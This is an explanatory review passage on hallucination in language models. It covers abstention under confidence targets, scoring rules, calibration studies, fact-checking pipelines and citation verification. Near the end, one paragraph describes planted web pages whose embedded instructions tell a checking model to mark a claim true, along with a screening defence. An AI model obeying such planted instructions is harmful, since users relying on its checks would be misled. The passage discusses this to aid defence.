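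An explicit rubric also reversed o4-mini's lead over GPT-5-mini in accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to answer rather than abstain, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. About 9% of GPT-5-mini's extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without that instruction, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

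Without the remedy, all four leading models scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer rose to 3 or 9 points. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at the 3-point penalty, and fewer than 90% at the 9-point penalty. With one exception, they abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough to avoid a negative score.

### Whether models act on the stated number

To follow a confidence target, a model must treat abstention as a possible reply, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the target. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested these three abilities separately on four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training.

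With a target of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed abstention (−0.8 percentage points). Without it, abstention fell by 5.5 points, although the rule requires it to rise. On 40% of the questions, the least consistent model abstained at one target but answered at a stricter one.

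The models might not have known how likely they were to be right, so Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the target) to 1 (following the rule), the average was 0.037.

A program outside the model can apply the target instead. In Moon's version, the model answers a question, then judges in a fresh conversation whether that answer is correct. The program uses a set of questions with known answers to convert the model's confidence in that judgement into a corrected probability that the answer is right, and releases the answer only if this probability exceeds t. At a target of 0.5, it released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of them were right. Instructing the model to write "I abstain" produced answers to only 7% of the questions, of which 82% were right, and earned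 a lower score. But when the program applied a correction from one set of trivia questions to another, it scored worse at a target of 0.75 than always abstaining, so the method needs labelled questions much like those that users will ask.

These were small models, but larger ones depart from the rule too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told GPT-4o and other models to pass on a four-option question if their confidence was below a stated threshold. They passed more often as the threshold rose. But Moon points out that GPT-4o passed on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, even though a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports the opposite mistake. Models kept answering hard questions as the penalty for wrong answers grew, and their average scores dropped below zero. Adding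 a sentence that told them to use their own stated confidence made no difference.

A stated penalty is therefore useful for scoring a model, but so far it has not reliably controlled the model's behavior. Developers can also train a model to follow the confidence target, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to do.

### Paying for an honest probability

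The threshold bet shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below t. A user who wants the number itself needs to award points by a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster more points on average for reporting its true belief than for reporting anything else.

Let r be the reported probability that a statement is true, and let o be 1 if it turns out true and 0 if not. The two most common rules are

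Brier score: (r − o)²

Logarithmic score: ln r if the statement is true, ln(1 − r) if it is false.

The table gives the average penalty for each probability that a model might report when it believes a statement with probability 0.7. A lower Brier score is better but a higher logarithmic score is better, so the table reverses the sign of the logarithmic score to make it a penalty too. The last column uses a rule that looks just as reasonable, in which the penalty is the absolute difference between r and o.

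| Reported probability | Brier | Logarithmic | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The Brier and logarithmic penalties are smallest when the model honestly reports 0.7. If the penalty is the plain distance, a model does best by claiming to be certain of anything it thinks more likely than not. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty for false certainty has no upper limit. This makes the logarithmic rule a strong deterrent, but it also lets a single bad forecast ruin an average.

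There is a close connection with the confidence target. Suppose the tester draws t at random between 0 and 1, lets the model answer whenever its reported probability is above t, and pays t points for an abstention. For a report r, the average payment is

r·o + (1 − r²)/2 = (1 + o)/2 − (r − o)²/2.

Only the last term depends on the probability the model reports, and that term is half the Brier score. Scoring the reported probability with the Brier score is therefore the same as testing the model at every confidence target at once.

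### Three models bet on six others

Betting seems a natural way to get such numbers. Todasco (2025) tried it in a small preregistered pilot, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*. GPT-5 generated 100 questions in mathematics and logic, such as whether 9,835,109 is prime, and a program checked the answers. Six models answered the questions, and three others, Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, then predicted which of the six had got each one right. The predictors saw the question and a short description of each model, without its name.

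The predictors worked through four rounds of 25 questions and received the results after each round. In the control runs they only said yes or no. In the betting runs they started with a million units of an imaginary currency, LLMCoin, and staked between 1 and 100,000 on every prediction, winning that amount if they were right and losing it if they were wrong. The total staked in a round could not exceed the predictor's current balance. Each predictor did three runs of each kind, which gave 5,400 predictions with stakes and 5,400 without.

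Accuracy was 81.5% with stakes and 79.1% without. With only nine runs per condition, a difference this large could easily be chance (p = .089). The gain was 4.0 percentage points for Grok, 2.3 for Qwen and 0.8 for Mistral. The stakes were not the only difference between the prompts, since one described the model as a careful forecaster and the other as an expert gambler.

Accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points from the first round to the last in the betting runs and by 2.9 in the control runs (p = .011). Part of that difference arose because the betting runs started lower, with 75.3% accuracy in the first round, before any feedback, compared with 79.4% for the control runs. By the fourth and last round, accuracy was 87.2% in the betting runs and 82.3% in the control runs.

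The predictors may have learned little more than which models were strong. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two managed 38% and 22%. Someone who always predicted success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time without reading the questions. That is higher than the predictors' average accuracy in both conditions and nearly matches the bettors' accuracy in the final round.

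The most striking result concerns the size of the bets.

| Stake in LLMCoin | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Only two of the 170 largest bets lost. Todasco concludes that betting did little to make the models more accurate but did make their confidence visible. The pattern is clear, but it comes partly from the rules of the game. A balance of one million spread over 150 bets allows an average stake of at most 6,667. By the last round the average balance had grown to 4.3 million, enough for average stakes of almost 29,000. Large bets were therefore easier to make in the later rounds, when predictions were also more accurate, and the table pools all four rounds. The pilot also had no runs in which the predictors stated a probability instead of betting, so it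 can't show that stakes reveal more than a direct question would.

### What the size of a bet reveals

Even-odds bets are not a proper scoring rule. If a prediction has a probability p of being right, a stake of s coins earns s(2p − 1) on average. When p is above one half, this grows in proportion to s, so a bettor who wants the most coins should stake as much as allowed. With a limited balance, such a bettor bets the cap on as many of the surest predictions as the balance allows and one coin on each of the rest. In the opening round of the pilot, that means about ten bets at or near 100,000 coins and 140 bets of a single coin. These stakes would show which ten predictions the bettor was surest of, but not how sure it was of each.

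A bettor who follows the Kelly criterion wants the fastest long-run growth instead, and so maximises the average logarithm of wealth. For a single bet of a fraction f of the balance, this average is

p·ln(1 + f) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 2p − 1. Someone who is 60% sure bets a fifth of the balance, and someone who is 80% sure bets three fifths. Here an observer can work backwards from the stake to the probability. After a Kelly bet the balance is 2p times its old size if the prediction was right and 2(1 − p) times if it was wrong, so its logarithm changes by the logarithmic score plus a constant. The same bet is a proper scoring rule for someone who values the logarithm of wealth and an improper one for someone who counts coins.

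Todasco's prompt told the models to maximise their final balance. A model doing so would stake the maximum on any prediction it thought more likely right than wrong, but about four fifths of the stakes lay between 1,001 and 40,000. The stakes can't be read as Kelly bets either. A stake of 40,000 is 4% of the opening balance, which for a single Kelly bet would mean a confidence of 52%, yet bets of this size or larger were right 99% of the time. The cap also prevents anyone more than 55% sure from placing a full Kelly bet in the first round, and a bettor has to divide the balance among 150 simultaneous bets. The stakes rank the predictions usefully, but converting them into probabilities would require calibrating them on a separate set of results.

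One fix is to subtract a penalty of s²/2 points from every bet, where s is the stake, from 0 to 1. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average gain is s(2p − 1) − s²/2. This is highest at s = 2p − 1, and the points awarded are then a rescaled Brier score. Todasco proposes using Brier or logarithmic scores in future versions.

A more serious limitation for hallucination is that the models bet on other models' arithmetic rather than on their own answers. Predicting that a small model will fail at modular arithmetic is different from noticing that one's own account of a court ruling is invented. The coins also existed only in the prompt, so they could affect the predictions only through its wording, whereas a score used in training can change the model itself. A market in which several traders bet against one another is a different design, and its price adds information that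 a single bettor's stake lacks.

### How far to trust a stated probability

A scoring rule can reward a model for reporting its true confidence, but that confidence may still be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Questions about future events are a good test, because a model can't have memorised the answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events. All the questions closed after 1 October 2025, the latest date in any of the models' training data. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

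| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 27.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.4% |

All five models were overconfident. A calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time when it is more than 90% confident. For some models, though, the last column covers only a few dozen forecasts.

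Nel also concludes that long reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2 had by far the worst Brier score, 0.433. This is probably a mistake. The prompt asked for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions but gave a number above 50 for 299 of the 300, so it was very likely reporting confidence in its own answer. A "no" with 95% confidence would then be scored as a 95% forecast of "yes". The table avoids this problem because it counts both a "no" at 95 and a "no" at 5 as 95% confident. GPT-5.2 was actually overconfident by about 15 points, much like Qwen.

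A larger study found better calibration but little knowledge. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, with no search and no background. They compared the models with a baseline that always forecasts the overall frequency of "yes". On events from mid-2025 onwards, the baseline scored 0.216, where lower is better. Four Claude models did slightly better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192. Qwen2.5 32B did about as well as the baseline, at 0.210, and the 7B version did worse, at 0.234.

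The Brier score splits into three parts that show where a forecaster falls short:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on how common "yes" is. For the later events, Li and colleagues report a score of 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193 for Claude Opus. A calibration error of 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points. Removing this error would lower the score only to 0.181, so the main problem was that the model was poor at telling which events would happen.

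The cutoff was imperfect, because about 480 of the "later" questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 had resolved by January 2026, when its training data end. However, Opus 4.1, whose training data end in March 2025, had the best score of all, so remembered outcomes can't explain why the Claude models beat the constant forecast. The models might well do better with search.

Forecasts are only an indirect guide to hallucination, which mostly concerns things that somebody already knows. Moon's experiment is more relevant because small open models rated their confidence in their own factual answers. Those ratings were nearly always close to the maximum, whether the answer was right or wrong, so a model that relies on them can't learn from a penalty when to abstain.

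### Catching contradictory probabilities with a Dutch book

Checking calibration requires knowing the answers, but contradictions between probabilities reveal some errors without them. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money from a forecaster whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the forecaster's probabilities break the rules of probability.

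Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example from forecasts of a share's return the next day, measured in standard deviations. In separate conversations, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would lie between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would lie between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would lie between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. If each probability is used as the price in dollars of a ticket that pays $1 when the event happens, a trader can buy the two narrow tickets for 78.33 cents and sell the wide one for 81.67 cents. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the $1 from one of the narrow tickets covers the $1 owed on the wide one, and otherwise no ticket pays. The trader keeps the difference of 3.34 cents either way, or about 1.1 cents per ticket traded.

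The researchers put 14 such questions to 15 models for each of 100 combinations of share and date, and calculated the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. This profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. At 0.199, at least one of Mistral's probabilities would typically have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set consistent. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

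How the questions were asked had a large effect on GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made its forecasts less consistent, and some of these remarks multiplied the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Asking each question five times hardly helped, because 95% of the answers were the same every time. Putting all 14 questions in one prompt removed almost all the inconsistency.

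The test can expose a faulty set of probabilities but can't certify a good one. Andrews and Sarkar note that someone who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. A model equally certain of an invented birthday would also pass if it gave every other date a probability of zero. If a model fails the test, however, a confidence target has no fixed meaning for it. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and its denial 0.4. At a target of 0.75, it should answer based on the first figure but abstain based on the second, which implies a probability of only 0.6 for the claim.

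## Checking claims against sources and exact tests

A model can give the same invented birthday every time, with complete confidence, so catching the mistake takes evidence from outside the model. For most factual claims that evidence is a document, but a program can run an exact test of some claims about code, numbers and mathematics.

### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose a model writes this short biography:

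"Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 with her husband Pierre. Eight years later she received a second prize, in Medicine, and she rehearsed her lecture on the train to Stockholm. She remains an inspiration to scientists."

A checker splits the text into single claims and sets aside the last sentence, which is an opinion. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, searches for evidence, decides whether the evidence supports the claim, and acts on the verdict. In this example, the search finds nothing about the train.

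| Claim, readable on its own | Evidence | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Several biographies agree | Supported | Cite |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | Several biographies agree | Supported | Cite |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | List of laureates | Supported | Cite |
| Marie Curie shared the 1903 physics prize with Pierre Curie. | List of laureates | Supported | Cite |
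| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Medicine in 1911. | The list gives Chemistry | Refuted | Correct |
| Marie Curie rehearsed her 1911 Nobel lecture on the train to Stockholm. | Nothing either way | Not enough information | Delete |

The repaired biography replaces Medicine with Chemistry and omits the train. A well-designed system checks the corrected sentence again, since rewriting can introduce a new error.

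Four of the six claims passed, or 67%. If the checker had split the year and the subject of the second prize into separate claims, five of seven would have passed, or 71%, for the same text. Percentages from checkers that split text differently are therefore not comparable.

The rewriting step matters because a search for "she received a second prize" finds nothing useful. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film it refers to.

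Search usually combines two rankings of passages, one by the words they share with the claim and one by similarity of meaning, as estimated by a neural network. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, merge the rankings by giving each passage 1/(60 + its rank) points from each list. A model then judges the claim from at most eight passages. Some claims need several searches. To check that the founder of Acme was born in France, a system may have to find who founded Acme, where she was born, and which country that town is in.

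Many systems merge "refuted" and "not enough information" into a single verdict, "unsupported". An unsupported claim may therefore be true.

### From FActScore to checkers of research reports

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) made this procedure standard with *FActScore*. They asked language models for biographies of 183 people. Human annotators divided each biography into atomic facts (short statements with one piece of information each), and other annotators checked those facts against Wikipedia. A model's score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the requests the model answered. ChatGPT scored 58% and InstructGPT, an older model, 42%. Scoring single facts made sense because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

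Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. Its estimate of a model's overall score was within two percentage points of the human figure. But wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts can cancel out in an average, so a close overall score doesn't guarantee that the individual verdicts are right, and someone repairing a text needs them to be.

SAFE, which followed in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google. It rewrites each fact to stand alone, discards irrelevant ones and runs up to five searches for each remaining fact. Zhao and colleagues compared both systems with their own, BAFE, which tries Wikipedia first and runs one Google search only for the facts that Wikipedia doesn't support. Three people with full internet access judged 786 facts from biographies, and their majority vote served as ground truth.

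| | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Minutes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore did badly partly because it could only use Wikipedia, while the human raters could also use other sources. For example, a true fact about a film may be missing from the actor's page.

Later systems cut the number of steps. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains one model to split a text and judge all its claims in a single call. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) maps which people, things and dates each sentence connects. It judges simple sentences whole, splits only complicated ones, and runs new searches only for their doubtful parts. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model, it used 26 model calls per response, compared with 125 for SAFE and 45 for VeriScore, another earlier system. On the sentences that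 both ElementCheck and VeriScore covered, they separated supported from unsupported ones about equally well, with balanced accuracy of 73.8% for ElementCheck and 74.4% for VeriScore.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported sentences that a checker passes and the share of unsupported ones that it flags. It is a much better guide than plain accuracy. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a checker given ten search results per sentence reached 79% accuracy but flagged only 16% of the unsupported sentences. About four fifths of the sentences were supported, so passing every one would have scored slightly higher. Giving the checker twenty results, or longer extracts from the pages, made it worse at finding errors. A new search for the doubtful part of a sentence raised the share of unsupported sentences it flagged from 16% to 52%.

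Claims in biographies are easy to check. AI research assistants such as OpenAI's and Google's "deep research" products write long reports from many sources, and a claim in one may depend on details scattered through a technical paper. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on 621 claims from 15 such reports. Their own checker reads the whole report for context, searches for documents, summarises them and asks follow-up questions about each one. All the systems below used GPT-4.1.

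| | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported share of accepted claims | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 56% | 41% | 24% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69% | 99% | 33% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83% | 88% | 14% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76% | 89% | 24% | $0.21 |

SAFE rejected most of the supported claims because it reads only snippets from search results. GPT-Researcher, a research assistant that Huang and colleagues repurposed as a checker, accepted almost any claim on the right topic. DeepFact-Eval reached 87% with the stronger GPT-5. Checking costs $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims.

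To establish the ground truth for this test, Huang and colleagues first asked specialists to judge claims in their own fields. They hid 143 claims with known answers among these, 120 of which contained planted errors. The specialists judged 61% of the 143 correctly. Even if they misjudged every sound claim, they must have missed more than a quarter of the planted errors. The specialists then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three successively stronger checkers, revising their own verdicts where the evidence persuaded them, and their accuracy rose to 91%. When a specialist had been right and the checker wrong, the specialist kept the right answer in 19 of 23 cases, so they were not simply deferring to the checkers.

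People are evidently better at reviewing evidence than at finding it. But two of the three checkers whose arguments shaped the final labels were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so its lead in the table may be partly due to its influence on those labels.

### What gets past an imperfect checker

Suppose an answer makes 100 claims, 10 of them false. A checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It flags 8 false claims and 9 true ones, so more than half its flags are mistakes. Of the 83 claims that pass, 2 are false. If the system deletes whatever the checker flags, the share of false claims falls from 10% to 2.4%, but the answer also loses 9 true claims.

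Wang and colleagues measured rates that can be used in the same calculation. With GPT-5.1, ElementCheck flagged 80% of unsupported sentences but also 33% of supported ones. With GPT-4o-mini, it flagged 56% of unsupported sentences and 13% of supported ones.

| | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Claims that pass | False share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 8 | 9 | 83 | 2.4% |
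| ElementCheck with GPT-5.1 | 8 | 30 | 62 | 3.2% |
| ElementCheck with GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 12 | 82 | 5.3% |

The stronger model rejected claims more readily, and deleting those it rejected would remove a third of this answer's true content. In the invented example, deletion is worthwhile if a false claim does at least 1.1 times as much harm as a true one does good. With GPT-5.1's rates, the threshold is 3.7 times.

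A checker's flags become less reliable as the model it checks improves. If only 2 of the 100 claims are false, the checker in the invented example still flags about 10 true claims but catches only 1.6 false ones on average, so 86% of its flags are mistakes. Deleting the flagged claims is then worthwhile only if a false claim does more than six times as much harm as a true one does good. It makes more sense to send them to a person, who would have to read about 11 claims instead of 100.

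If an answer contains 10 false claims and a checker has an 80% chance of catching each one, with independent misses, it catches all ten 11% of the time. About nine in ten such answers therefore still contain a false claim after checking.

### Looking things up before answering

Retrieving documents before the model answers can prevent errors that a later check could only find and repair, but the model may still use the documents incorrectly.

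For its GPT-5 release in 2025, OpenAI ran a controlled comparison that gave models the same questions with search on and off. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* covers seven models, which got between 3.7% and 37.7% of their claims wrong when asked for biographies. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* covers five of the seven, with rates from 1.0% to 5.7%. Even assuming the two missing models had the highest rates without search, the average for the other five fell from 5.5% to 3.0%. Search had less room to improve accounts of general concepts, where the lowest rate fell only from 0.8% to 0.6%. This fits the idea that retrieval helps most with facts that are rare in the training data.

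Requests from real users were harder. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong with search available, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* also reports scores from memory and with a search tool. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 31% from memory and 73% with search, and GPT-5 scored 56% and 78%. The two tests use different questions, so the gaps don't measure how much search helps. Another test in the suite measures whether long answers stick to a document the model has been given. Gemini 3 Pro had the best scores from memory and with search but scored 69% on this test, below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74%, which suggests that knowing more facts doesn't make a model more faithful to a document.

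A hallucination can be as small as one wrong word. Min and colleagues found that ten of 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity, a chatbot with a search engine, each contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence on a name, number or date. In one, Perplexity called a baseball player the league's Pitcher of the Year when he had been its Pitcher of the Week. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three tools on a fixed set of documents and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses. Google's NotebookLM, which cites passages from the user's documents, had them in 2 of 15 responses, ChatGPT in 6 of 15 and Gemini in 4 of 10. With so few responses, the difference between the tools could be due to chance.

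Comparing the answer with the same document can catch errors of this sort. But if the document is wrong, the checker will approve the error unless it searches independently.

### Checking citations

A citation can make a claim look checked when it hasn't been, so a checker has to establish that the source exists, supports the claim, and is trustworthy.

Software can do most of the checking of whether a cited source exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected web addresses that ten models and research assistants had cited and requested each page. When a page failed to open, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. If they found a copy, they counted the page as real but since removed, and if not, they counted the address as invented. Depending on the system, 5%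 to 18% of addresses failed to open and 3% to 13% counted as invented. Google's research assistant, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rates of both, although it also cited the most addresses, at 113 per question. The rates of invented addresses are approximate, because some of those pages may have existed without being archived.

Rao and colleagues then let three models test their own links with a small program and replace the bad ones. The share of links that failed to open dropped from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, gpt-5-nano, ran the same program but kept proposing addresses it had just flagged. The program could not classify 10–20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

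A link that opens may still lead to the wrong article. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a medRxiv preprint in which Shin, Lee and colleagues studied this problem. They had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 cardiology reviews with web search on, and compared all 8,050 references with PubMed, the main index of medical research. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. Of the faulty references, only 0.6% were entirely invented, while 77% had a valid PubMed number that led to a different article.

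Yesil Science describes these as real papers cited for claims they never made, but a reference with the right title and the wrong number would also count. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, graders asked the model for references on orthopaedic treatments. Of the 2,736 references it gave, 37% had a wrong PubMed number, but only 7% were invented. Just under half had no errors. A checker should therefore look up the title and authors as well as the number, and compare the results.

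Shin and colleagues also tested an automatic checker on 270 references that experts had judged. It caught 60 of the 62 faulty ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. At these rates, a check of 100 references with 10 faulty would flag about 11, only one of them wrongly. Matching a reference to an index entry is evidently much easier for a model than judging a claim about the world. The test covered only one specialty, though, and other systems may need more correction. Shi's *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* reports invented references at rates from 2.9% to 36.8% across six medical research systems.

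Checking that a source supports a sentence is harder than checking that it exists, because someone has to read the source. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) audited search chatbots and research assistants by breaking their answers into statements and comparing each with its listed sources. The share of citations that supported their statements ranged from 40% to 80%. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes subtler failures in drafts of a cancer guideline. Both models exaggerated, calling modest effects "practice-changing", and the GPT model took the wrong data from a study 15 times. In these cases the source exists and is on the right topic, so only comparing the details reveals the error.

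Research assistants that divide the work among several agents can also mix up sources when they combine their notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a system in which one agent plans the report, others write research notes, and a writer combines them. Each note has its own reference numbers, so source 3 differs from note to note, and the writer can easily cite the wrong source. Annotators compare each sentence of the report with the plan, the notes and a list of verified addresses to find out whether a researcher or the writer introduced a mistake.

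Human authors make such mistakes too. Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu cite an estimate that 25% of citations in medical journals are inaccurate. A fair audit of a research assistant would check human-written references the same way, because the journal estimate and the model rates use different definitions.

Even an accurate citation may point to a weak source. *Peer-reviewed by human experts* had specialists examine an AI-written review of research on training one limb to strengthen the other. Of its 62 citations, 52 pointed to open-access copies. Some of these were early drafts that differed from the published article, and the model had counted copies of one work on different sites as separate references. It also relied on summaries of research instead of the original studies. Counting working links would not have revealed any of these problems.

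*DeepResearchEval* (2026) points out that checking a report's citations tests whether the sources support the claims, not whether the claims are true, and skips every sentence without a citation.

### How source checks fail

Splitting a sentence badly can change what it claims. "Critics said the drug caused strokes" may become "The drug caused strokes", which is perhaps false. A checker that divides a sentence into very small facts may also pass each of them without testing how they fit together. Wang and colleagues keep the whole sentence available to the checker for this reason.

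A list of claims also leaves out the user's question. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that VeriScore gives credit for true claims that are irrelevant to the question. When they removed these claims, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 points for every model that answered at length. Changing the source of evidence or the model that judged it affected the results more than any of the five training methods they studied.

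A check can fail even when the search finds all the necessary evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues tested one small open model on 293 claims. They first used collections so small that a single search returned all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The final answer was still "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, and the model had the full evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of the 33, the model itself gave no definite verdict. In the other 18, it gave one, but the program's safety rules overturned it. For example, the model correctly reasoned that a claim about Labor Day was false but entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no passage that supported the claim, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information".

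Search mattered more when the researchers replaced these small collections with realistic ones, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the model plan further searches didn't recover the loss, and in the small collections it had taken two to nine times as many model calls. Anyone building a checker needs to know whether it fails to find evidence or misreads it, because more searching won't fix misreading. Larger models may misread less, although ten judges from eight model families showed the same kinds of abstention and overturned verdicts.

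A checker may find no sources on an obscure subject. Rejecting every claim without a source will delete true claims about little-known people, and accepting them all will let fabricated ones through.

The opposite danger is planted evidence. Anyone can publish a web page, and a single false page may be the top result on a topic that few people write about. A page can also contain instructions to the model, such as to mark the claim as true. Pavlíček and colleagues' program guards against one version of this by screening the model's follow-up searches for embedded instructions. Requiring several sources helps only if they are independent, because ten sites that copied the same press release count as one source.

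Language models write a growing share of the sources that a checker might use. One example is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. *LLMpedia* (2026) compared it with an encyclopedia that a model had written from memory, checking claims about the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia subjects against Wikipedia. Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's, but 1.8% of its claims were false, compared with 0.8% for the encyclopedia written from memory. This is weak evidence that copying from sources does harm, because Grokipedia's articles were more than three times as long, and length can lower accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 500 words rather than 100, the share of supported claims fell from 94.5% to 90.5% because the model ran out of facts it could reproduce reliably. Still, an article that reads like Wikipedia is clearly not a substitute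 for it, and a checker that finds one model's mistake repeated in another model's article may treat the repetition as confirmation.

Finally, a passage can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The Curie biography's statement that she shared the 1903 prize with her husband passed a check, but a reader would conclude that the two of them won it alone, when Henri Becquerel received half. Similarly, both sentences in "The company appointed a new director in March. By June its profits had halved" may be accurate, but together they suggest that the director caused the fall, which may be false. Huang and colleagues planted mistakes from a list that includes this kind of error, the merging of separate facts into a misleading claim. Catching it requires checking what the paragraph implies, which claim-by-claim methods don't do.

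Counting every claim equally also hides how much an error matters. In *MAD-Fact*, Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare two answers to a question about China's largest ethnic minority, each with one false claim. One names the right group, the Zhuang, but gives an outdated population, and the other names the wrong group. They weight claims by importance and have several models debate each claim with the help of search.

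### Running code and checking proofs

Some claims can be checked without sources. A model can write a one-line program to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and the program returns 1 every time. Within its domain, such a checker neither flags correct answers nor passes wrong ones, which are the two kinds of mistake considered in the arithmetic above.

Most code is harder to check than that, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. Passing them proves that the code works on those inputs, but is only evidence that it works on others. Suppose a model writes a function to find the median of a list, and the tests use lists of three, five and seven numbers. A function that returns the middle item of the sorted list passes them all, but it gives the wrong answer on a list of four numbers, where the median is the average of the middle two.

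A formal proof can cover every input. The author writes the statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. If any step fails, the program rejects the whole proof, regardless of whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it or how persuasive it sounds.

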